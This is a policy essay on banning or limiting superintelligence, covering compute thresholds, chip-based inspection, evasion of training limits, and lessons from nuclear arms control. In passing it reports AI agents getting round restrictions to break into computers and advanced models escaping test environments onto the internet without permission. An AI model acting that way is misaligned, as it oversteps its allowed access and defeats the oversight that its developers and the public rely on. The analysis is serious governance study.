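| Getting round restrictions to break into computers | OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, and security testers use similar skills legitimately |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A court would have to compare the help with what a textbook provides |
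| Deceiving people | A system that bluffs in a card game also deceives |
| Modifying its own functions | An agent that rewrites its own instructions might qualify |

The precursor approach has the advantage that officials can test existing systems for these traits, whereas a ban on only finished superintelligence might take effect too late. But Reason points out that a single trait would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that made it. In the bill's press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors state that current AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI. By their account, the bill would outlaw systems that companies are using now.

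Some of that reach is intentional. Casar wants to immediately stop AI from developing new AI, and the proposed department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from existing systems. But Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. The harder problem is that developers often only discover what a system can do after training it. Because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, a court would have to decide which abilities a developer should have expected.

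In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This would be a narrower target than the existing bill's, but the existing bill mentions the term only once and does not define it. Researchers already use AI to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so legislators would still have to decide how much human involvement makes the process legal. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty had a similar problem with missile defences based on "other physical principles", and their wording led to years of dispute.

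In September, President Donald Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. American officials may therefore call an ordinary chatbot "super intelligence", a term Sanders and Casar use for a system that doesn't exist.

### Counting compute instead

Compute is easier to define than intelligence. Legislators can set a threshold in operations, and a developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk and requires its developer to assess that risk. According to Biometric Update, a 2025 American bill would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

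Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of an Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Chips fall short of their maximum because they spend time waiting for data. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so in that time one chip performs:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ operations

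Dividing 10²⁶ by this figure gives about 29,000 chips. These chips, with their servers and cooling, would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much electricity as about 30,000 American homes. The same calculation gives the number of chips needed for the other thresholds.

| Training threshold | Where it appears | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | Ban in MIRI's draft treaty | 290 |
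| 10²⁵ operations | Pause in the Sanders-Casar bill; EU presumption of systemic risk | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ operations | Testing under the 2025 American bill | 29,000 |

A project with 29,000 chips is hard to hide, but 290 chips would fit in one room.

### How inspectors could check a training limit

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether inspectors could check large-scale AI training as they check nuclear activities. The comparison works best for AI chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and register every later sale or move. They could then visit data centres and check that a random sample of the chips was still there, much as the IAEA accounts for fissile material. Inspectors would have to detect attempts to divert chips to secret sites and to tamper with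 those at known sites.

States would also have to report their large data centres. The locations can be sensitive, but Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Satellites and electricity records could help find large unreported sites. As with secret nuclear plants, inspectors would probably depend on tips from national intelligence agencies.

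The last task is to establish what the chips have been doing. Baker draws on a method that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the program and copies of the model at intermediate stages. Inspectors would take the fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer which recorded run produced each one. They would then repeat short stretches of that run to check that the record was genuine, and add up the computing operations it used. A fingerprint that did not match any recorded run would be evidence of a secret run.

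Large runs are easy to catch this way because they use so many chips. If a company has 100,000 registered chips and uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who check ten at random have about a 97% chance of finding at least one used in it. If the forbidden run needs only 290 chips, ten checks have about a 3% chance, and inspectors would have to check around 1,000 chips to raise it to 95%. A lower limit on training therefore means inspectors have to check many more chips, even if every chip is registered and no one has altered the fingerprints.

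Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verification would be no worse than the ones states had already managed in nuclear arms control. By rough calculations, the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. The strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear agreement had no known major failures, though Baker found only a few serious attempts to cheat that would have tested these systems. Each had replaced a weaker system, and some of the weaker ones failed. Baker therefore recommends starting early with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly if they later wanted a strict agreement.

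This optimism depends on equipment that both developers and governments would trust. Inspectors need to see enough to detect a violation without learning a company's trade secrets or giving saboteurs access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and several colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. If a government defeated one layer, another might still expose the violation. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

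Measuring compute is also different from measuring danger. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the INF Treaty banned. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can yet reliably predict whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside such systems, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz, who write mainly about military AI, think it may be too early for formal arms control and suggest that states begin with confidence-building measures, such as being more open about their research.

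### How a fixed threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling by roughly two-thirds each year. If that continued, the compute needed for the training run in the example would shrink as follows.

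| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |

In the fifth year the run would fall below even MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Faster chips would further reduce the number of chips needed, but not the number of operations. Baker suggests lowering thresholds as algorithms improve, but every reduction brings more universities and small companies under the rules. MIRI's draft would instead ban research that makes dangerous training more efficient. That ban would be far harder to verify than a limit on large runs, because much of that research consists of ideas and small experiments. Inspectors would have to watch scientists as well as machines, which was one reason the Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected ordinary inspection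 in 1946.

Developers could also divide a training run among many sites. Chips working on one model have to exchange results, and slow connections between distant data centres used to make this impractical. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing. A developer could spread 29,000 chips over 29 sites of 1,000 each, and every site would look fairly ordinary.

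Sometimes the developer would not have to divide the chips. A US bill published on GovInfo defines a covered data centre by a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. The 29,000 chips in the example could complete their run in one building and stay below that threshold. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would be much harder to evade. A single group of that size would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer trying to cheat would have to coordinate many hidden groups.

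Copying a trained model avoids the training threshold. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights (the numbers that training produces) of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can use it without performing those operations. They could also train it further for a new purpose, and an additional 10²³ operations would take 29 chips 100 days. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit at that level for further training, but running a copied model unchanged involves no training. A limit on training therefore has to be in place before a dangerous model exists. Once one does, governments would also have to protect or destroy every copy.

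Despite these weaknesses, a compute limit could delay the first superintelligence, even if it could not keep later versions that need less compute from spreading. The first one, if anyone can build it, would probably need a great deal of compute, because the most capable systems so far have come from some of the largest training runs. The length of the delay would depend mainly on the pace of algorithmic progress, which AI systems are beginning to speed up.

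### The case for resilience and ordinary regulation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject non-proliferation for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments could keep powerful AI in a few hands only through intrusive controls, which would have to become stricter as training became cheaper. The controls would also concentrate power in the few permitted developers. If most of society relied on one or two models, a flaw in one could cause damage everywhere at once.

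They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, regardless of who has the technology. Software companies can use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. These measures protect against harm from foreign developers and criminals as well as from law-abiding companies, and they are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives.

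Others emphasise the benefits a ban would prevent. Daniel Castro, president of the American technology policy institute ITIF, called the Sanders-Casar plan "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but preferred a more measured approach.

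Ordinary regulation can still be strict. Rep. Lieu's office describes a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down completely, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency shutdown order. The bill would generally cover AI developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from it. The 29,000-chip run would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour for each chip, which is above the first threshold, but $69 million at $1 an hour, which is below it. The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap, since a new company could build a very dangerous system before it had sold anything.

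Resilience is a strong defence against misuse, because defenders can use AI too and most attacks will be limited, but it is much less convincing against loss of control over a superintelligence. Better passwords and DNA screening might not stop a system that could find weaknesses nobody had considered, and society might have no chance to learn from a first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is likely, at least in the form its critics fear, so their disagreement with MIRI is mostly about what AI will become. Someone who is unsure could reasonably want both resilience against existing systems and preparations to inspect very large training runs in case inspections become necessary.

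### Where governments stand in December 2026

The American government opposes international control. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and described AI as a race in which the winner simply "wins". An order he signed in June invites developers to share models with the government before release, but the process is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The government does control chips, though more to compete with China than for safety. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

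Congress may become more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, and Casar thinks a ban on recursive self-improvement could attract some Republicans. The Sanders-Casar bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

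Chinese leaders speak more favourably about cooperation. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, though mainly to share the technology and coordinate rules, not to prohibit superintelligence. China also opposes American export controls on chips, which complicates any plan to register and track chips. Chinese officials could see a register as a way for Washington to enforce those controls, and American officials could suspect China of using talks to get them lifted.

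When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in the city that day, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). Neither leader announced a limit on training, compute or research.

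Trump and Xi had agreed at earlier meetings in 2026 to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Better communication could be useful in an emergency, much as the direct line between Washington and Moscow was after the Cuban missile crisis. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the two countries to go further and agree on basic inspections and safety standards. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

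In September, all members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI and favour applying existing rules, according to Forkast, a trade publication. The principles do not forbid an international agency, but governments that dislike the idea can cite them.

The United Nations has a process for discussing AI but no power to limit it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other participants. It scheduled the dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or order a developer to stop. The panel could still help governments agree on what the danger is, which they would probably have to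 do before negotiating a limit.

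## Is a threat that does not yet exist easier or harder to govern?

Governments have not agreed to limit superintelligence, so any answer has to come mainly from their earlier attempts to control weapons. The table lists those attempts by date, along with the two still under way. "Expected usefulness" means how useful governments believed a weapon would be at the time, and some entries are matters of judgement.

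| Case | Stage when control was tried | Expected usefulness | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Existing, little used | Some | None agreed | Ban, largely kept |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Crude early versions | Low for balloons, high for later aircraft | Attacks are plain to see | Ban lapsed, bombing spread |
| Fission research, 1939–40 | Idea | Unknown, possibly decisive | None | Secrecy broke down |
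| Fission bomb, 1946 | A few bombs, all American | Very high | International ownership and inspection | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Research | Very high | Fallout from tests | Neither side proposed a ban to the other |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Feasible, none deployed | Low | Tracking of launches | Ban, no confirmed breach |
| Multiple-warhead missiles, 1967–70 | Research, then flight tests | High | Flight tests, visible from abroad | No ban |
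| Spread of nuclear weapons, from 1968 | Deployed by a few states, absent elsewhere | High for some states | International inspectors | Nine nuclear-armed states, fewer than feared |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Design ideas | Low, though the Joint Chiefs objected | Observation at sea | Ban, kept |
| Missile defences of unknown type, 1972 | Idea | Uncertain, later high | Satellites and other remote instruments | Disputed rule, ended in 2002 |
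| American and Russian arsenals, 1972–2026 | Large arsenals | Very high | Satellites, later inspectors too | Limits for decades, now expired |
| Unnamed weapons of mass destruction, 1975 | Unidentified | Unknown | None possible | No treaty |
| Radiological weapons, 1979 | Tested and dropped | Low | Weak | No treaty |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes | Limited | No inspections | Ban, kept so far |
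| Autonomous weapons, from 2013 | New, limited use | High | Very hard, since autonomy is in the software | Talks continue |
| Superintelligence, from 2025 | Research | Possibly decisive | Inspection of chips and data centres, untested | No agreement |

Early bans on explosive bullets, blinding lasers, and nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed have largely held. No great power was counting on any of these weapons when it gave them up. Governments expected much more from the fission bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the multiple-warhead missile, and they built all three.

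### Why early control can be easier

A state that bans a weapon before building it has nothing to dismantle. Scharre and Lamberth add that its armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon, and no part of the bureaucracy has an interest in defending it. They cite a study by Sean Watts, which found that weapons already built into military operations tend to resist regulation. Watts found a mixed record for new weapons, so acting early helps but does not guarantee that regulation will succeed.

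Early on, fewer governments may have to agree. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison counted two AI superpowers, the United States and China. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, estimated that these two controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed to build advanced models. As training gets cheaper, more states and companies will be able to build these models, and an agreement will need more signatures.

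A new weapon may also have to go through a stage of development that outsiders can see. Hydrogen bombs and multiple warheads both needed full-scale tests, which other countries could detect without sending inspectors. Once the tests had succeeded, that chance to detect development was gone.

Before a weapon exists, rivals may also be unsure who would get it first, and a government that could easily lose the race has a selfish reason to call it off.

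### A toy calculation: how confidence ends support for a ban

Suppose two states can either race to build a powerful technology or agree not to. The numbers are invented and serve only to show the logic. A state gains 10 if it wins the race and loses 10 if its rival wins. The race also carries a 10% risk of a disaster that costs each state 50, whoever is ahead. If p is a state's chance of winning, racing is worth:

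10p − 10(1 − p) − 0.1 × 50 = 20p − 15

A ban that both states keep is worth 0 to each. If each has an even chance of winning the race (p = 0.5), racing is worth −5, so both should prefer the ban. If one state's chance rises to 80%, racing is worth +1 to it and it no longer wants a ban. Its rival, with a 20% chance, expects −11 from racing and wants the ban more than before. A state prefers racing once its chance of winning exceeds 75%. Each government acts on its own estimate of that chance, so if both put theirs at 80%, both will race, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

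The 1907 Hague conference fits this pattern, since the governments that expected to do well in aviation opposed renewing the ban on aerial bombing. The Baruch Plan fits less well, because in 1946 the United States proposed the agreement while it was ahead, and the Soviet Union rejected it while behind. The calculation assumes that a ban leaves both sides equal, but under the plan the Soviet Union would have stayed behind for years while the United States kept its bombs.

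Even two states that prefer a ban may end up racing. A state that stops alone is certain to lose and still faces the risk of disaster, for a payoff of −15. A state that cheats while its rival complies gets +5. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, unless it can check that the other has stopped. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth sees a similar problem between Washington and Beijing, because President Trump believes the United States is slightly ahead and has no reason to slow down, while China cannot ease off without losing.

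Kluth thinks the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, may be a better comparison. The toy numbers produce a game of Chicken if a race between two states raises the risk of disaster to 40% while a single developer keeps it at 10%. With even odds, racing against a determined rival is worth −20 and giving way −15. Each state would rather give way than race a determined rival, but each also has a reason to look as if it will never give way. Better evidence about the danger would help here, because a government fully convinced of it might stop without waiting for a treaty.

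### Why early control can be harder

People may not grasp how terrible a weapon is until someone uses it. Scharre and Lamberth give poison gas and nuclear weapons as examples. But foresight is not always enough. Governments understood before the First World War that bombing could harm civilians in cities, and still failed to prevent it.

Early rules also depend on guesses about how a technology will develop. In 1899 the delegates at The Hague banned shells that spread poison gas but not the release of gas from canisters, and Germany used that gap in its early gas attacks in the First World War. The delegates also failed to foresee that bombers would be hard to defend against, and this difficulty made attacks from the air much more tempting. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans have a better chance when they describe what a weapon is meant to do, as the ban on blinding lasers did,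 and leave out technical details that may change.

That advice is hard to follow with superintelligence. A company that builds a laser to blind people knows what the laser is for, but an AI developer may train a system for something else and only then discover that it has a dangerous ability. A rule based on intent would not cover the accident that most worries people who fear loss of control.

Disagreement about the risk also makes a race more likely. In the toy calculation, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 2% instead of 10% will race if it thinks it has a better than 55% chance of winning, while one that puts it at 20% will not race however likely it thinks it is to win. Forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differ by at least that much, and there has been no disaster to settle the disagreement.

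Hopes of a great benefit have the same effect. If winning is worth 20 instead of 10, racing is worthwhile at anything better than even odds. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in AI because it could amplify state power. Nobody expected bombs on the seabed to cure diseases or make a country rich, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require governments to give up benefits that are still imagined and so have no obvious upper limit.

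### What Scharre and Lamberth found

Scharre and Lamberth group the reasons arms control succeeds or fails into desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and the danger of upsetting a stable balance between rivals. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it in practice and check on one another, and on how many of them have to take part. Control has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible, but Scharre and Lamberth regard it as the exception and say that states usually compete in military technology without any limits.

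Military value matters most in whether governments give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet governments have mostly given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective. Gas still has some military value, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that make it hard to breathe, see and shoot. But for most governments, the suffering gas causes and the fear of retaliation with gas outweigh that advantage.

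Complete bans on weapons have worked better than rules about how to use them. Between the world wars, governments tried to limit which targets submarines and bombers could attack, but those limits collapsed in wartime. Complicated rules survived in the treaties between Washington and Moscow, where only two parties had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference. States have broken treaties and kept informal promises, and Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains them more than law does.

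Two older cases, both involving weapons already in use, show why timing alone explains little. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, at least against Christians, but it let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, and armies everywhere were using it by the end of the twelfth century. In Japan, tens of thousands of soldiers carried guns when the country invaded Korea in 1592. After 1603, a new government that had ended a long period of civil war gathered the gunsmiths in one city, put them on salaries and ordered almost nothing from them. Production fell to a few hundred small guns every second year, in a country with half a million samurai.

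Japan restricted firearms for about 250 years, although they were effective and already in wide use. One government controlled the gunmakers and had defeated its rivals at home. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannons were more than two centuries old and useless against them. The case suggests that having no serious competitor can matter more than acting early, which is discouraging for any technology that great powers compete over.

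One weakness of the scheme is that historians usually judge a weapon's value after they know what happened to it, so they may conclude that states never much valued a weapon because they gave it up. Records from the time help guard against this. American officials wrote down their doubts about seabed missiles before the treaty, and people in the laser programmes told Human Rights Watch during the campaign that the weapons would add little. There is much less evidence of this kind for the medieval cases.

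### Whether timing matters once usefulness and checking are taken into account

A fair test would compare weapons that were equally useful and equally easy to monitor, and that differed only in when governments tried to control them. Among weapons that great powers badly wanted, late attempts produced more agreements than early ones. Nobody stopped the fission bomb, the hydrogen bomb or the multiple-warhead missile in advance, but Washington and Moscow later limited their arsenals for half a century. Those limits still left each country able to destroy the other, while an early ban would have had to achieve far more to succeed. The comparison is therefore partly between different goals.

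Early bans on weapons of modest value have a fair record, but two attempts failed, one to ban radiological weapons and the other to ban weapons nobody could name. Late bans can also work, as those on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions show.

Some weapons allow a comparison between an early and a late attempt at control, which at least holds the weapon constant. For gas, the late attempt worked better. The ban of 1899 failed in the First World War, but the one governments agreed in 1925, after they had seen what gas did, mostly held on the battlefield. Use had revealed the horror of gas without giving either side a lasting advantage. For missiles with multiple warheads, the early opportunity was better. A ban on flight tests in 1967 would have treated the United States and the Soviet Union alike. By 1970 it no longer would have, because testing had given the United States a lead and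 made the Soviet Union want to catch up.

Comparing only weapons that are equally useful and equally easy to check also leaves out part of the effect of timing, because waiting can change both. It can make a weapon harder to check, as it did when warheads were placed inside missile silos, and more valuable to armed forces that have learned to rely on it. Timing may therefore matter a great deal through these changes, even if it has little influence of its own.

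The table has only 14 cases, excluding the two attempts still under way. Sorting them by early or late, useful or not, and easy or hard to check gives eight groups, with fewer than two cases each on average. The cases also aren't independent, because the same two governments dominated most of the negotiations after 1945, and Scharre and Lamberth find that one successful agreement often makes the next one easier.

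The choice of cases may also be misleading. Historians write about attempts to limit weapons that led to a treaty or a dispute, while a government's quiet decision not to pursue a weapon may leave little record. Scharre and Lamberth cite American and Soviet restraint over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons as limits that worked without a formal agreement. A list of negotiations will miss most such cases, as well as weapons that nobody tried to stop.

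The comparison includes no case of the kind most relevant to superintelligence, in which rival powers seriously negotiated a ban on a weapon that both badly wanted, that neither had tested and that each could have watched for from outside. The hydrogen bomb came closest, but Washington never proposed a ban. The record therefore shows that governments are reluctant to try early control of a very promising weapon, but it gives much less evidence about what would happen if they did try.

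Early action seems to help mainly when no one is clearly ahead and the technology still has to pass a stage that others can see. It has not overcome a strong belief that the weapon will be worth having.

### How far the answer carries over to AI

Governments made nuclear weapons, but companies make most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. Private development makes control harder because companies profit from pressing ahead and can lobby against limits. It could also make control easier, because a government has legal power over companies on its territory but not over a foreign army. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The two tasks are connected because a government that cannot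 restrain its own companies has little to offer a rival in negotiations.

AI is also useful for almost everything. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" is a far less clear rule than "no gas", and compare it to promising not to industrialise in the late nineteenth century. States of that period did restrict a few industrial products, such as explosive bullets, so a narrow rule on particular AI systems may be possible. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, considers traditional arms control ill-suited to AI as capable as people and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

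Peaceful and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI, but the line is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They think nuclear technology has a clear divide because power stations do not need bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. Yet the Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected ordinary inspection because the two uses share so many steps, and diplomats have argued about the same problem in Iran's enrichment programme for two decades. Still, an inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, while an AI model that helps a chemist design medicines may also help someone design a poison.

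Ease of copying affects the choice between early and late action more than any other difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Each new warhead needs scarce fissile material, but anyone can copy a released model, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further. Waiting to set limits is therefore a much worse option for AI than it was for the bomb, but that does not make governments more willing to act early.

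The value of more AI may also never level off, a difference Klyman and Piliero include in their comparison of the two technologies. Once a nuclear power can survive an attack and still destroy its enemy's cities, another thousand warheads add little, which helped Washington and Moscow accept equal limits. If a more capable AI system always brings a further advantage, two rivals will never reach a point where both have enough. Fear of losing control could create such a point, because a government convinced that the next system would escape its makers would see no advantage in building it first. But governments do not yet agree that such an escape is likely.

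The industry that might build superintelligence already exists. ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, and the same companies, chips and engineers serve today's customers and work on future systems. Seabed missiles had no such industry behind them in 1971. A ban on superintelligence could leave existing products on the market, but it would threaten investments companies have made in the expectation of much better ones. In this variant of the Collingridge dilemma, society may come to depend on a technology's forerunners before its most dangerous version is possible.

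### Whether AI needs a Hiroshima

In September 2026 the American magazine Foreign Affairs published a critique of the nuclear analogy. According to a Russian translation, Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, its main objections are that the analogy makes nuclear governance look more successful than it was and obscures basic differences between the two technologies. It also notes that AI has had no equivalent of the bombings of 1945, which turned fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all recently disclosed that advanced models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. The news alarmed Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and had not caused large-scale damage. The article argues that they probably cannot produce the lasting pressure that a system of oversight needs, and that waiting for something worse would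 be too dangerous.

Klyman and Piliero made a similar point two years earlier in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and hope that governments will regulate AI without a comparable catastrophe.

The history supports this only in part. Hiroshima persuaded the American government to propose international control, but it also made the Soviet Union hurry to build a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years later. The Cuban missile crisis, in which no city was destroyed, led to a direct line and a partial test ban within a year. Governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit, seabed weapons and blinding lasers without any disaster. But every agreement limiting a weapon as valuable as the bomb came after people had seen what it could do, so the critics are right about the cases AI most resembles.

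A near miss might be enough to prompt governments to regulate AI if it frightened the leaders who have to act. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev spent 13 days facing the prospect of a war that could have killed them. The attack on Hugging Face frightened specialists, but it didn't put any head of government in comparable danger.

### Whether the nuclear analogy is useful

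Leaders of AI companies like to compare AI with nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, while OpenAI's Sam Altman often refers to the IAEA. The comparison flatters the nuclear record, according to a Foreign Affairs article summarised in Romanian in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. The article argues that superpower pressure and the cost of the programmes often stopped the bomb from spreading, and that the system for controlling nuclear weapons could do little about determined states such as India, Pakistan and North Korea. Luck also helped during the Cuban missile crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

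Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, worry that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Klyman and Piliero also suggest other models, especially agreements that restrict behaviour rather than technology. One example is the 2015 promise by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks. Another is the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which required warning of dangerous manoeuvres. A similar agreement could require notice of AI accidents or large training runs. Klyman and Piliero also point out that the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space.

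Rules about behaviour work better against governments misusing AI than against loss of control. They depend on someone being able to possess the technology safely and choose how to use it. If building a superintelligence is itself the dangerous act, a promise to use it responsibly comes too late. Rules on giving notice of large training runs are the exception, because they apply before the system exists.

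Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, gives the fullest defence of the comparison. Hatz reviewed 43 works, found through academic databases and the web, that study some part of nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early years of the technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Most acknowledge large differences between AI and nuclear weapons, but Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because its main uses do not require the two to be alike.

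Nuclear strategy is useful first as a source of concepts for describing how AI differs, because strategists have spent decades working out what makes a balance between rivals stable. In one model in the review, which combines a nuclear arms race with a race for a patent, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. The danger is also particularly high when competitors are closely matched. This complicates the toy calculation, in which even odds make a ban most attractive, because rivals may have the best reason to agree when failing to agree is most dangerous.

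Nuclear history also provides warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in another country's lead. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. In their view, the United States and China are unlikely to reach a comparable bargain until they share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Differences between nuclear weapons and AI can be as instructive as similarities, since they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI before anyone tries it.

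Finally, Hatz thinks the history widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Someone who proposes international control of AI chips today can point to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report as a precedent, even though its plan failed.

The review is better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of whether it improves policy. Hatz included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, and left out those that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case in enough depth, so the sample leans towards people who found the analogy worthwhile. Hatz also repeats two warnings from the works, that there was only one nuclear age and that nobody can rerun it with different decisions.

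A wider range of options can include more dangerous ones. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* recounts that a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI in 2024, and that the American energy secretary later called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2".
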